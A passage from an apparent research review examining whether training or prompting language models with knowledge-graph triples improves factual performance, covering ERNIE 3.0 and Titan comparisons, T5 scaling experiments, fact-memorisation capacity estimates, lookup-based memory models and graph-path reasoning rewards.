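| Poetry and couplets | 0.05 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| Total | 540.5 | | 1,217 | |

The knowledge graph supplied 0.7 billion of the 540.5 billion tokens, or 0.13%. Repetition raises its share to 7 billion of 1,217 billion, or about 0.6%. These shares are approximate because the repetition multipliers apply after a program has shortened long documents for some of the exercises, which would make the share of triples somewhat larger.

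ERNIE 3.0 trained on 375 billion tokens, less than a third of the repeated corpus. If training drew on each source in proportion to its size in that corpus, about 2.2 billion of those tokens came from the graph, which is about three passes through it. In Moiseev and colleagues' experiment, T5 made about seven passes through its triples.

The knowledge graph could have a large effect despite its small share of the tokens, because it states facts compactly. Its 50 million facts take up 0.7 billion tokens, or about 14 each, while a web page may contain only a few facts, or none, in hundreds of tokens. But when ERNIE 3.0 beats another model, the text is the first explanation to consider, because encyclopedias and Baidu's own sites make up over half of the corpus, counting repeats. A model trained on less of that material would be at a disadvantage even if Baidu had left the graph out.

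### The scores

Sun and colleagues compared their models with PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and GPT-3, none of which had a triple exercise. PanGu-α is a family of Chinese models trained on Huawei's Ascend processors, and its 13-billion-parameter version is the closest in size to ERNIE 3.0. Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese company Inspur, has 245 billion parameters, close to Titan's 260 billion. *YUAN 2.0* (2023), a paper on Yuan's successor, describes Yuan 1.0 as similar to GPT-3 in architecture and trained on 5 terabytes of text.

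All the scores below are zero-shot, meaning the models answered without fine-tuning on the task or examples in the prompt. CKBQA consists of questions that can be answered by searching a knowledge graph. CKBQA-sub leaves out those that need background knowledge about China. WebQA draws its questions from Baidu Zhidao, a question-and-answer website. CMRC2018 is a reading test in which the answer is a passage from an article.

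| Model | Parameters (billions) | Triples in training | CKBQA | CKBQA-sub | WebQA | CMRC2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 13 | No | 14.2 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 10 | Yes | 20.6 | 18.3 | 30.7 | 16.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | No | – | 14.8 | – | – |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245 | No | – | – | 40.5 | 27.4 |
| Titan | 260 | Yes | 24.1 | 22.8 | 45.3 | 30.4 |

The CKBQA scores are percentages of correct answers. The other two columns average exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the answer key, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

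On WebQA, ERNIE 3.0 leads PanGu-α by 20.9 points, and Titan leads Yuan by 4.8. ERNIE 3.0 makes 23% fewer errors than PanGu-α, while Titan makes 8% fewer than Yuan, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the smaller lead. On CMRC2018, the lead falls from 6.2 points to 3.0, and the reduction in errors falls from 7% to 4%.

Yuan's figures are consistent with its own paper, *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which reports 40.467 on WebQA and 27.37 on CMRC2018. The paper's WebQA citation is for a different dataset of the same name, which combines text and pictures. This is probably a mistake, since the paper lists its score directly beside ERNIE 3.0's.

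The averages hide some disagreement between the two measures:

| Lead of the model with triples | Near 10 billion | Near 250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| WebQA, exact match | 17.4 | 7.4 |
| WebQA, F1 | 24.5 | 2.2 |
| CMRC2018, exact match | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| CMRC2018, F1 | 6.3 | −5.0 |

On WebQA the lead shrinks by both measures, though much more by F1. On CMRC2018 it grows by exact match but becomes a deficit by F1, with Titan scoring 44.2 and Yuan 49.2. The fall from 6.2 to 3.0 averages two opposite trends, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of scale.

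On CMRC2018, Yuan had an F1 of 49.2 but an exact match of only 5.6, which suggests that it often wrote the right words with others around them. Titan's developers capped the length of its answers based on the typical answer length in the dataset, which would help it match the reference answers exactly. Wu and colleagues mention no such cap for Yuan.

Yuan may not even have had the articles in its prompts. Wu and colleagues write that it answered the questions of both tests "without any auxiliary information". Taken literally, this means that on CMRC2018 Yuan answered without the article, which PanGu-α and both Baidu models had in their prompts. An F1 near 50 would be surprisingly high without the article, so Wu and colleagues' wording may be loose. If it is accurate, the comparison was unfair to Yuan.

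### A weak opponent at 10 billion parameters

ERNIE 3.0's 20.9-point lead on WebQA depends heavily on PanGu-α's score of 9.8, and there are good reasons to think a text-only model of that size could have done much better.

ERNIE 3.0 trained on 375 billion tokens, more than four times as many as the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α. That gap is larger than the one between the full corpora, which contain 4 terabytes of data for Baidu and 1.1 for PanGu-α. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, used the full corpus only for their 200-billion-parameter version. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version on a 100-gigabyte selection for 84,000 steps of 1,024 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, or about 88 billion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of computation, and by that measure ERNIE 3.0's training was about three times as large, although it is the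 smaller model.

Zeng and colleagues call their models under-trained, because the error was still falling when training stopped. Increasing PanGu-α from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters raised its WebQA score only from 9.1 to 9.8, and its CKBQA score fell slightly. Something other than size seems to have limited these scores.

ERNIE 3.0 probably also benefited because WebQA's questions come from Baidu Zhidao, a website whose text is in its training corpus. That text belongs to a category that Baidu repeated seven times. Baidu also included a set of short questions and answers, typically 15 tokens long, and repeated it 40 times. Training on this material would teach a model to give short answers to short questions, and the material may have included some of the test questions with their answers. PanGu-α had some similar text, as Zeng and colleagues list a dataset called BaiDuQA and Baidu's encyclopedia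 among their sources, but Baidu had far more of its own websites to draw on.

ERNIE 3.0's lead is 6.4 points on CKBQA, whose questions suit a knowledge graph, and 20.9 points on WebQA. If triples were the main reason for the lead, it should be larger on CKBQA. The two tests differ in difficulty and marking, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it fits the explanation based on Baidu Zhidao's text better than the one based on triples.

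ERNIE 3.0 also did much better than PanGu-α on tests that have little to do with stored facts. On a test that hides a word in a People's Daily newspaper article, it scored 66.1 to PanGu-α's 43.8. Much of this lead may come from how Baidu ran the test, because ERNIE 3.0 chose among the words in the article, while PanGu-α had to generate the missing word freely. Baidu also restricted ERNIE 3.0's answers on CMRC2018 to passages from the article, while Zeng and colleagues let PanGu-α generate any text. This restriction alone could produce a lead of several points on CMRC2018.

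Inspur's 13-billion-parameter versions of Yuan would have been a better comparison, because each was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is close to ERNIE 3.0's total. Sun and colleagues list no WebQA or CKBQA scores for them, but they do compare ERNIE 3.0 with a 13-billion-parameter Yuan on nine Chinese language tasks with a small number of training examples. ERNIE 3.0 scored higher on six, the same on two and lower on one, and its average lead was 1.3 points. These tasks, such as classifying news or choosing the right idiom, don't measure factual recall, but they do show that ERNIE 3.0 was no longer far ahead once the other model had trained on a comparable amount of text.

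### Does the lead really shrink?

Yuan, the model compared with Titan on WebQA, had none of PanGu-α's disadvantages. It trained on 180 billion tokens from a 5-terabyte corpus, slightly larger than Baidu's. So the text-only model in the comparison near 250 billion parameters was larger than the one in the comparison near 10 billion, but it also had a different developer, a larger corpus and twice as much training.

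The lead could shrink just because the comparison model was stronger. If a text-only model with 10 billion parameters, trained on all of Baidu's text, would have scored 26 on WebQA, then ERNIE 3.0's gain from everything besides its size and training text would be about 5 points. That is the same as Titan's lead over Yuan, so the gain would not have shrunk. We can't rule this out, because nobody trained that model.

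The lead of 4.8 points near 250 billion parameters is uncertain too. Sun and colleagues tested Titan before its training had finished and expected it to improve, so the final lead may have been larger. But Titan had the advantage of training on text from Baidu Zhidao, which Wu and colleagues don't list among Yuan's sources (though Yuan's web pages may include some of it). If the lead did shrink, one possible reason is that Baidu made Titan 26 times larger than ERNIE 3.0 but trained it on the same knowledge graph.

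Yuan's score does support the narrower conclusion that, on WebQA, a much larger model with enough text could more than make up for whatever triples added at 10 billion parameters. Yuan had no training task that used triples, but it scored almost 10 points higher than ERNIE 3.0, which had one.

### GPT-3 and the questions in English

The comparison with GPT-3 seems to suggest the opposite. On CKBQA-sub, ERNIE 3.0 outscored GPT-3, which has 17 times as many parameters, by 3.5 points, and Titan outscored it by 8.1.

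These scores are a reasonable argument for triples. CPM-1, a Chinese text-only model with 2.6 billion parameters, scored 13.5 on these questions. The two smaller PanGu-α models scored about 14, and GPT-3 scored 14.8. GPT-3 has almost 70 times as many parameters as CPM-1 but scored just over one point higher, while both models trained on triples did clearly better. Perhaps ordinary text rarely includes the kinds of facts needed to answer these questions, in which case a graph could supply facts that a larger model would not learn by itself.

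However, GPT-3 was trained on very different text. According to Zeng and colleagues, 92.6% of the words in its training data were English. Baidu tried to allow for this by removing questions about China and having people translate the rest into English. But the questions still came from a Chinese dataset, and answers about lesser-known people or works may be common in Chinese text and rare in English. Translation can also introduce errors, or names that don't match the ones in GPT-3's training data. PanGu-α and CPM-1 were trained on Chinese text, but much less of it than ERNIE 3.0. Yuan, a large Chinese model trained only on text, is the obvious model to settle the matter, but it has no score on CKBQA.

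Baidu's knowledge graph may have given its models an advantage on CKBQA. If CKBQA's questions are based on facts that are also in the graph, the test overstates the general benefit of triples, as MetaQA does for models trained on WikiMovies.

Baidu also asked people to grade the models' answers to some of its own questions. On 11 factual questions that didn't require knowledge of China, Titan averaged 1.55 out of 2 for accuracy and GPT-3 averaged 1.36. That is 17 marks against 15 out of a possible 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

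On a larger set of 30 factual questions in Chinese, ERNIE 3.0 averaged 1.03 for accuracy, PanGu-α 0.60 and Titan 1.30. CPM-1 also averaged 1.03, although it has about a quarter of ERNIE 3.0's parameters and was trained without triples. Thirty questions are too few to rank the models, but if triples had greatly improved ERNIE 3.0's factual knowledge, it would probably have beaten CPM-1 here.

### The one ablation

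Sun and colleagues ran one experiment that isolates the effect of the triple exercise. They trained a small model with and without it, then fine-tuned both versions to name the relation between two marked entities in Chinese sentences. The sentences came from two datasets, SanWen, which uses literary texts, and FinRE, which uses financial news.

| Test | Without the triple exercise | With it | Gain | Share of errors removed |
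|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanWen, F1 | 75.56 | 77.36 | 1.80 | 7% |
| FinRE, F1 | 58.19 | 59.75 | 1.56 | 4% |

This is much better evidence than the comparisons with other companies' models, and the gains are about the same as those of the early systems built on BERT. But the model has 12 layers, the same as BERT's base version, which makes it roughly a hundredth the size of ERNIE 3.0.

SanWen and FinRE also test a skill the model practises during training, naming the relation between two entities in a sentence. This practice may have improved its scores, whether or not it remembered any facts from the graph. Fu and colleagues' method of training another copy with the relations shuffled among the triples would help to separate the two effects. A closed-book test of the same two small models would also have been useful, since Baidu's larger models had their most striking leads on closed-book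 tests.

ERNIE 3.0's CKBQA score can't confirm the effect of the triple exercise, or of any other single difference between the models, because PanGu-α and CPM-1, the models it is compared with, also differ from ERNIE 3.0 in their text, architecture and other training exercises. Sun and colleagues nevertheless present the score as further confirmation that the triple exercise works.

The additional experiments in the Titan paper don't fill the gap, because none of them removes the triples. They compare ways of scoring answers, measure how a prompt's genre and length settings affect the output, and test the exercise of recognising machine-written text, again on a 12-layer model. The omission is understandable, since a second training run would be expensive. Sun and colleagues write that they "believe" knowledge-enhanced training helps with closed-book questions, and that wording suits the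 evidence. Moiseev and colleagues' work with T5 is better controlled, because it compares training with and without triples at several sizes, though none above 11 billion parameters.

### What Baidu did next

If triples had clearly improved performance at 260 billion parameters, Baidu would have had a strong reason to keep training on them. Its later publications don't make clear whether it did so. The model card for *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B*, which has about 300 billion parameters, presents joint training on text and images as a key innovation.

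The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with around a trillion parameters that handles text, images, audio and video. The report lists web pages, books, scientific publications, code and "structured knowledge sources" as text data. The last of these could include a knowledge graph written out as sentences, but it could equally mean tables or other databases. Baidu doesn't say how much of this data it used, and doesn't mention triples or a graph in that description.

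The training method has changed more clearly. ERNIE 5.0 learns text by predicting the next tokens, and its developers describe no separate task that hides the relation in a triple. They may have dropped that task because it didn't help enough or didn't suit a model that learns from text, images and sound by the same method. They could still have kept the triples by mixing them into the training text.

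## Do the gains from training on triples shrink as models grow?

The gains grew with model size in the experiment that covers the widest range of sizes. Moiseev and colleagues trained T5 models with about 250 million, 800 million and 11 billion parameters on the same Wikidata triples, and the largest model gained the most. But the growth is clear only on FreebaseQA and WikiHop, whose questions come from knowledge bases, and even there the largest gain is under three points. Most other work on training with triples uses only one model size or a few small ones.

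### Three sizes of T5

All three models trained on the 35.7 million masked triples and web text, then on each benchmark's own questions. This table gives their gains in points, calculated from the test scores, over the original T5 or the T5 with extra web text, whichever scored higher.

| Benchmark | 250 million | 800 million | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | +0.05 | +1.28 | +2.23 |
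| WikiHop | +0.86 | +1.89 | +2.85 |
| TriviaQA, matched to Wikidata | +0.68 | +0.42 | +1.08 |
| Natural Questions, matched to Wikidata | +0.65 | +0.43 | +0.65 |
| TriviaQA, all questions | +0.38 | −0.36 | +1.33 |
| Natural Questions, all questions | −0.08 | −0.28 | +0.47 |

On the first two benchmarks, the gains grow with model size whichever unit is used. As the models got larger, training on triples removed 0.1%, 1.9% and 4.1% of the errors on FreebaseQA, and 1.1%, 2.4% and 3.8% on WikiHop.

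The "matched" rows should be the fairest test, because people wrote those questions independently of Wikidata but Wikidata may contain the answers. Moiseev and colleagues kept a question if a triple links an entity named in the question to the answer. They didn't check that the triple has the right relation, so Wikidata will lack the answers to some of these questions. The gains look flat, but the matched part of Natural Questions has only 462 test questions, so 0.65 points is three questions.

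Moiseev and colleagues also report scores on a second set of held-out questions for each benchmark. The matched part of Natural Questions has 1,160 questions in this set, and its gain grows with model size, from 0.4 to 1.4 to 2.7 points. FreebaseQA's gains are 0.7, 0.7 and 1.6 points, so the smallest model's near-zero result on the test questions was probably bad luck. On the full versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the largest model gains only 0.1 points. The gain therefore seems to grow with model size on questions that Wikidata can answer, but to be roughly zero on trivia in general.

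The growth is much steeper in Moiseev and colleagues' graph, where the gain on WikiHop reaches 5.4 points for the largest model. They measure every gain against a T5 trained on extra web text. For the two smaller models, this baseline is nearly always stronger than T5 without the extra text. But the extra text made the largest model worse on all six tests, possibly because T5 had already trained on the same collection. A user could skip the extra text, so the graph exaggerates how much more the triples would help at 11 billion parameters than at smaller sizes.

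Their choice has some merit, though, because the model with triples also trained on that text. If the text harmed both models equally, the triples offset the harm and added another 2.9 points on WikiHop, so their full effect was 5.4 points. The gain grows with model size under either comparison.

The largest model's shorter training run also covered the triples only about 1.4 times, instead of 7. Its gain might have been even larger with equal training.

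### Facts, or practice at filling in names?

Some of the gain over the extra-text baseline may come from practice at producing names and dates rather than from the facts in Wikidata. In the triples, the blank always replaces the name of an entity or a value such as a date. T5's usual training on web text puts blanks in random places, so the model often has to fill in ordinary words. Moiseev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that T5 gets considerably better at closed-book questions if the blanks in its text fall on names and dates. A third baseline, trained on web text with names and dates blanked out, would have separated the two effects.

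They did run a related comparison, with sentences in place of triples. KELM is a corpus of 15.6 million sentences that Agarwal and colleagues made in 2021, by fine-tuning a T5 to rewrite Wikidata triples as English. Moiseev and colleagues used the same snapshot of Wikidata for their triples, so both versions contain the same knowledge, and they blanked out the same entities. (They never hid relations, because a program can't reliably find the words for "cast member" in "John Travolta played Vincent Vega in Pulp Fiction".)

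Across the six tests and three model sizes, models trained on the triples scored higher than those trained on the sentences in 13 of 18 comparisons, but by only 0.3 points on average. The difference was largest for the 11-billion-parameter model, at 0.6 points. Writing facts as triples rather than sentences thus has little effect on what the model learns, but it avoids the work of generating and checking millions of sentences.

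The MetaQA experiment used a much smaller knowledge base, made up of film triples. The 800-million-parameter model made about 380 passes through them, which gave it the 47-point gain on questions that need one triple. On two-hop questions, such as who directed the films that a certain person wrote, it beat the better baseline by only 0.8 points, and on three-hop questions by 1.1. The model had learned individual triples but could rarely chain them. Moiseev and colleagues tried only one model size here, and a larger model might do better at chaining.

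### How many facts fit in a model?

Moiseev and colleagues attribute the growth to capacity, arguing that 35 million triples are hard for a small model to memorise. Other researchers have measured how much a model can store, so this explanation can be checked.

Knowledge is usually measured in bits. Choosing one of D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits, so a fact with 1,024 equally likely values takes ten. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. The birth date has 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits, and the other details bring the total to about 48 bits per person. With 20 million people, each name adds about 3 more, so the whole set contains about a billion bits.

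Allen-Zhu and Li turned these facts into sentences, trained models on them from scratch and used each model's errors to calculate how many bits it must have stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, the billion bits would fill a model with about 500 million parameters. The 2-bit figure held across many model sizes and designs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on this work and a 2025 estimate of 3.6.

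The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for Wikidata. Suppose each triple takes 25 bits, enough to pick one object from about 34 million.

| Facts | Number | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The triples in the T5 experiment | 35.7 million | 0.9 billion | 0.45 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Wikidata's links between entities | 262 million | 6.6 billion | 3.3 billion | 6.6 billion |
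| All Wikidata statements | 1.62 billion | 41 billion | 20 billion | 41 billion |

These numbers are accurate only to within a factor of a few. Many relations have far fewer plausible objects and so need fewer bits (an occupation might take 12), but the model also needs bits to learn how to spell the names, and some statements contain long identifiers.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a much larger figure in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters on real facts and found that the number of facts a model could memorise rose in proportion to its size. Extrapolating from this, they estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

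That estimate assumes 15 billion triples, but the database software probably reached that number by counting pieces of statements rather than whole ones. At the same rate of about 67 parameters per triple, 1.62 billion statements would need about 110 billion parameters, and the 262 million links between entities would need about 17 billion. These figures are within a factor of three of those in the table's 1-bit column, which also assumes that the model sees each fact about 100 times in training. Current large models could hold most of what people would want from Wikidata if their training repeated it often enough.

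### Capacity or repetition?

Capacity explains part of the T5 result. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model could hold 0.5 billion bits, little more than half of the 0.9 billion in the triples, even if it stored nothing else. But the middle model could hold 1.6 billion bits, so capacity doesn't explain why the largest model gained more than the middle one.

A more serious difficulty is that none of the models trained for more than seven passes, far fewer than these rates require. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models could accurately memorise almost nothing in fewer than 35 passes. Those models were small and the test was strict, measuring how many facts a model could learn with at least 95% of them right. Even so, T5 seems unlikely to have learned more than a fraction of the 35.7 million triples. The large gain on WikiMovies, after 380 passes, fits this explanation.

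If too little repetition limited what the models learned, the larger T5s may have gained more because they learn more from each repetition. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 study in which models with 7 billion parameters were much better at learning facts than models with 1 billion. If so, a larger model gains more from the same triples, at least when it doesn't already know them from text.

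Several other findings suggest that triples are an expensive way to fill a model's parameters:

- Lu and colleagues found that a fact and its reverse took up as much room as two unrelated facts. Blanking out subjects as well as objects, as in the T5 experiment, may therefore add a good deal to the load.
- Facts that follow from other facts cost extra too. A model that had to memorise the longitudes of companies and the differences between them did no better than one with unrelated longitudes and differences.
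- Later facts overwrote earlier ones, so a batch of triples early in training may not survive to the end.
- Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as many tokens of useless text. After 100 presentations of each fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the useless text.

Putting a special token in front of every useful passage greatly reduces the last problem. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, it cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, because the model learned which passages to remember. Presenting each fact 1,000 times reduced the loss to a factor of 1.3 without any token. Triples separated by commas might act as a similar signal, since they look unlike web text, but T5 did about as well with KELM sentences, which suggests that this wasn't a large advantage for it.

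### Too much repetition

Repeating the triples more often can backfire. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained seven models from scratch, with 137 million to 3 billion parameters. They took 28,108 Wikidata triples about things like capitals, colours and materials, and removed every training paragraph that contained all the words of any one triple. Then they inserted each fact as a sentence, such as "The capital of X is Y", between 10 and 10,000 times. After training, they tested whether each model preferred the right answer to three wrong ones written by GPT-4.

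Scores rose with repetition up to a point and then fell, eventually below those of models that had never seen the inserted facts. Lv and colleagues call this memory collapse. They describe a model's score P after F repetitions of each fact with the curve

P(F) = a · Fᵇ · e^(−cF)

where a, b and c are constants fitted to each model. The middle term makes the score rise with practice, and the last makes it fall when F is large. The peak is at F = b ÷ c, so a model with b = 0.1 and c = 0.0002, for instance, would do best at 500 repetitions.

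Larger models peaked at fewer repetitions. A second formula predicts the best number from the computation C that goes into training, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

best F = A ÷ C^α + E

A, α and E are again fitted constants. This "knowledge infusion scaling law" is meant to let developers find the best dose for a large model by experimenting on small ones. The best dose also depends on the amount of other text. With 75 or 100 billion tokens instead of 58 billion, the peak moved to higher repetition, probably because the models had more time to forget between one sentence and the next.

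At any given number of repetitions, the larger models retained more of the facts, which agrees with the trend in T5, so their earlier peak doesn't mean that they benefit less. The threshold applies to how many times each fact is repeated. The experiment used the same 28,108 triples throughout, so it doesn't establish a limit on how large a knowledge base a model can train on.

The collapse seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, in which 1,000 presentations of each fact worked better than 100, possibly because Lv and colleagues trained their models on statements and tested them on questions, without fine-tuning in between. A model trained on the same sentence thousands of times might store the fact but fail to produce it when asked "What is the capital of X?". Varying the wording made little difference except in the smallest models, but Lv and colleagues tested this only at 100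 repetitions. The T5 models had far too little repetition for collapse to explain their small gains on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

### Looking the triples up instead

If storing facts in parameters is inefficient, a model could learn to look them up instead. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built models that do this. Later work calls them limited memory language models.

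They first had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents and used the results to train a smaller model, which marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples. They also inserted a lookup into the text before each fact. For example, a sentence about Napoleon's birth has a request for (Napoleon, birth date) and the database's answer just before the date.

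In pretraining, the model learns to write the request and to use the answer, but the training program leaves the answer out of the error calculation, so the model isn't trained to memorise the date. When the model later writes a request, a program inserts the value from the database entry with the most similar wording, and the model continues writing.

Each baseline has the same design as the model it is compared with and was trained on the same articles, but without the lookups. FactScore is the percentage of claims in model-written biographies that a reference source supports. In T-REx, the model fills in a fact missing from a statement.

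| Design and size | FactScore, baseline | With lookups | Gain | T-REx, baseline | With lookups | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 10.7 | 20.6 | 9.9 | 41.2 | 54.6 | 13.4 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 14.4 | 23.9 | 9.5 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 10.1 | 30.6 | 20.5 | 46.3 | 54.1 | 7.8 |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 14.0 | 31.9 | 17.9 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 6.1 |

These gains are far larger than T5's, and an ablation confirms that they come from the database. Without it, the 382-million-parameter model fell to 12.8 on FactScore and 38.5 on T-REx, below its baseline on both. The triples come from the same articles the baseline was trained on, so they add no new facts. They help because the model can look them up while it generates text.

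The table provides little evidence about scale because the larger model in each pair is only two or three times the size of the smaller. The gains hold steady in the GPT-2 models and shrink slightly in the Llama 2 models. The choice of design matters more to the gains than the difference in size.

A follow-up suggests that triples aren't the best thing to look up. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced them with short stretches of ordinary text. A program finds the stored item whose vector is closest to the one the model has computed at that point in the sentence, so the model doesn't write out a request with an entity and a relation. They trained both kinds of model at two sizes, along with standard models on the same Wikipedia text. The table shows gains over the standard models.

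| Test | Triples, 135 million | Triples, 360 million | Free text, 135 million | Free text, 360 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.0 | 8.1 | 22.0 | 23.9 |
| PopQA (lesser-known entities) | 12.0 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 20.9 |
| T-REx | 4.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| FactScore | 12.7 | 12.9 | 24.6 | 24.2 |

The gains from free text were two to four times those from triples on every test except T-REx, where the missing facts are the objects of triples. But the free-text setup also had a larger store, with about 240 million items against 145 million triples, and a new search method that can use the whole context. Feldman and colleagues credit both the richer facts and the better search. Searching the free text with written questions instead of vectors gave worse results, so at least some of the improvement came from the search.

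The gains from triples rose slightly with model size on two tests and fell on three, but the range of sizes is again too narrow to show a trend. *KARLA* (2026) describes a related method for making a model answer from an existing knowledge base instead of one extracted from the training text.

### Graph paths as exercises

Niraj Jha's group at Princeton uses triples to teach reasoning. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025) starts from a medical knowledge graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical terms and their relations. A program follows a path through the graph, for example from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia, where each condition can cause the next. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the path into a multiple-choice question about a patient, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out the reasoning that leads to the answer.

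They fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 24,000 such exercises with paths of one to three triples. They then tested it on ICD-Bench, 3,675 questions they generated from the same graph. The fine-tuned model beat the open models they compared it with by 10 to 20 points, and it also beat OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On medical tests from outside the graph, the advantage over the original QwQ nearly vanishes:

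| Test | QwQ | After training | Gain | Gain with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.62 | 82.72 | −2.90 | −1.70 |
| PubMedQA | 71.00 | 76.00 | +5.00 | +0.17 |
| MedMCQA | 69.26 | 71.03 | +1.77 | +1.63 |
| MMLU, medical part | 90.46 | 90.64 | +0.18 | +1.34 |

The last column compares the two models when each answers several times and gives its most common answer. The average gain is 1.0 points with single answers and 0.4 with voting. Dedhia and colleagues argue that these tests mostly reward recall, while their own test, ICD-Bench, requires reasoning. That may be partly true, but ICD-Bench also shares its graph, question format and question writer with the training exercises, so a model trained on them has a large advantage on it.

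They also report that the gains are greatest on the hardest questions, where the original QwQ scores almost zero. But they define a question as hard if the original QwQ usually gets it wrong, so almost any different model of similar ability would show its largest gains on those questions.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, went a step further and used the paths to grade the model's reasoning. After fine-tuning on 19,660 exercises, a 14-billion-parameter model called Qwen3 practised on another 5,000 by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and a program strengthens whatever earns a high reward. A correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 1. The reasoning earns a separate reward:

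path reward = 1.2 × (share of the path's words that appear) + 0.3 if at least two appear

The reward for reasoning is at most 1.5, and repetitive text earns less. The path "diabetes mellitus", "kidney diseases", "anemia" has five words, so reasoning that mentions four of them earns 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.26, over ten times the reward for the right answer. The formula takes almost no compute, but it is a crude measure of reasoning because it checks only for words from the names of the entities. For example, "anemia causes kidney diseases" would earn as much as the correct statement.

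Fine-tuning on all 24,660 exercises gave 76.0% accuracy on ICD-Bench, and the combined method gave 83.6%. On questions with paths of five triples, longer than any in training, the combined method led by 11.1 points. The combined method also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers would probably have produced some of the 7.7-point overall improvement. But when Kansal and Jha compared several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model, correctness plus the path reward worked best, so the graph does seem to have contributed something.

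Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, used a similar method with a graph of 19,755 triples that began with a single textbook. Language models extracted triples from the book, another model suggested more, and two others checked them all. On 3,000 questions from this graph, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters scored 78.1% before training, 87.3% after fine-tuning and 89.5% after practice with path rewards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.8% without this training. Stephen and Jha note that similar training would probably improve Gemini too, and that they haven't tested their model on anything outside the book's graph.

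A better baseline for this work would be a model trained on the same number of exercises that Gemini wrote without a graph. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations often helps by itself, and a comparison with Qwen3 or QwQ before fine-tuning includes that gain in the graph's apparent effect. Dedhia and colleagues found that QwQ improved more from 8,000 exercises with three-triple paths than from 8,000 with single triples. The graph is therefore useful for making harder exercises, although Gemini may also have written more detailed explanations for the longer paths.

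None of these experiments shows how the benefit changes with model size. Kansal and Jha chose a method using their 8-billion-parameter model, then applied it unchanged to their 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model beat Dedhia and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model by 9.4 points on the hardest questions and lost to it by 2.5 points on the easiest, but the two were built from different starting models and trained differently.

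## Do stronger models gain less from triples placed in the prompt?

Stronger models usually gain less when the questions are about facts they could have learned from text. In experiments from 2023, the largest model in a family nearly always gained less than the smallest. In a 2026 study of medical questions, triples often lowered the scores of models that were already doing well. But triples about invented facts, which no model could know, helped weak and strong models about equally. Size therefore seems to matter mainly because larger models already know more.

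### From question to prompt

KAPING, the 2023 system by Baek and colleagues, links a question to an entity and fetches that entity's triples. It ranks them by relevance with an existing model, MPNet, and writes the top ten above the question.

In one example, Baek and colleagues asked GPT-3, "Where did Alex Chilton die?" Without triples, it answered that Chilton, an American musician, died in a car accident in 1979. With triples in the prompt, it correctly answered that he died of a heart attack in New Orleans in 2010. When they replaced the triples with false ones, it answered that he died of pancreatic cancer in Los Angeles. If a model follows the prompt this closely, whether triples help or hurt depends on the quality of the search that finds them.

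Most of the models did best with five or ten triples, and the scores of Meta's OPT models dropped sharply at 15 and 30. Adding triples also slowed the models down. An OPT model with 2.7 billion parameters took 1.9 times as long to answer with ten triples as with none, and 3.8 times as long with 30.

### Eleven models in 2023

Baek and colleagues tested 11 models on two sets of questions written for knowledge bases, WebQSP and Mintaka. They ran WebQSP once with triples from Freebase and once with triples from Wikidata. Mintaka has more complex questions and uses Wikidata. T0 is a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and AlexaTM is Amazon's model. The table shows each model's gain in points over its own score without triples.

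| Model | Parameters (billions) | WebQSP, Freebase | WebQSP, Wikidata | Mintaka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| T5 | 3 | 12.0 | 22.0 | 7.8 |
| T5 | 11 | 15.4 | 20.3 | 5.8 |
| OPT | 2.7 | 21.2 | 25.6 | 13.2 |
| OPT | 6.7 | 14.2 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
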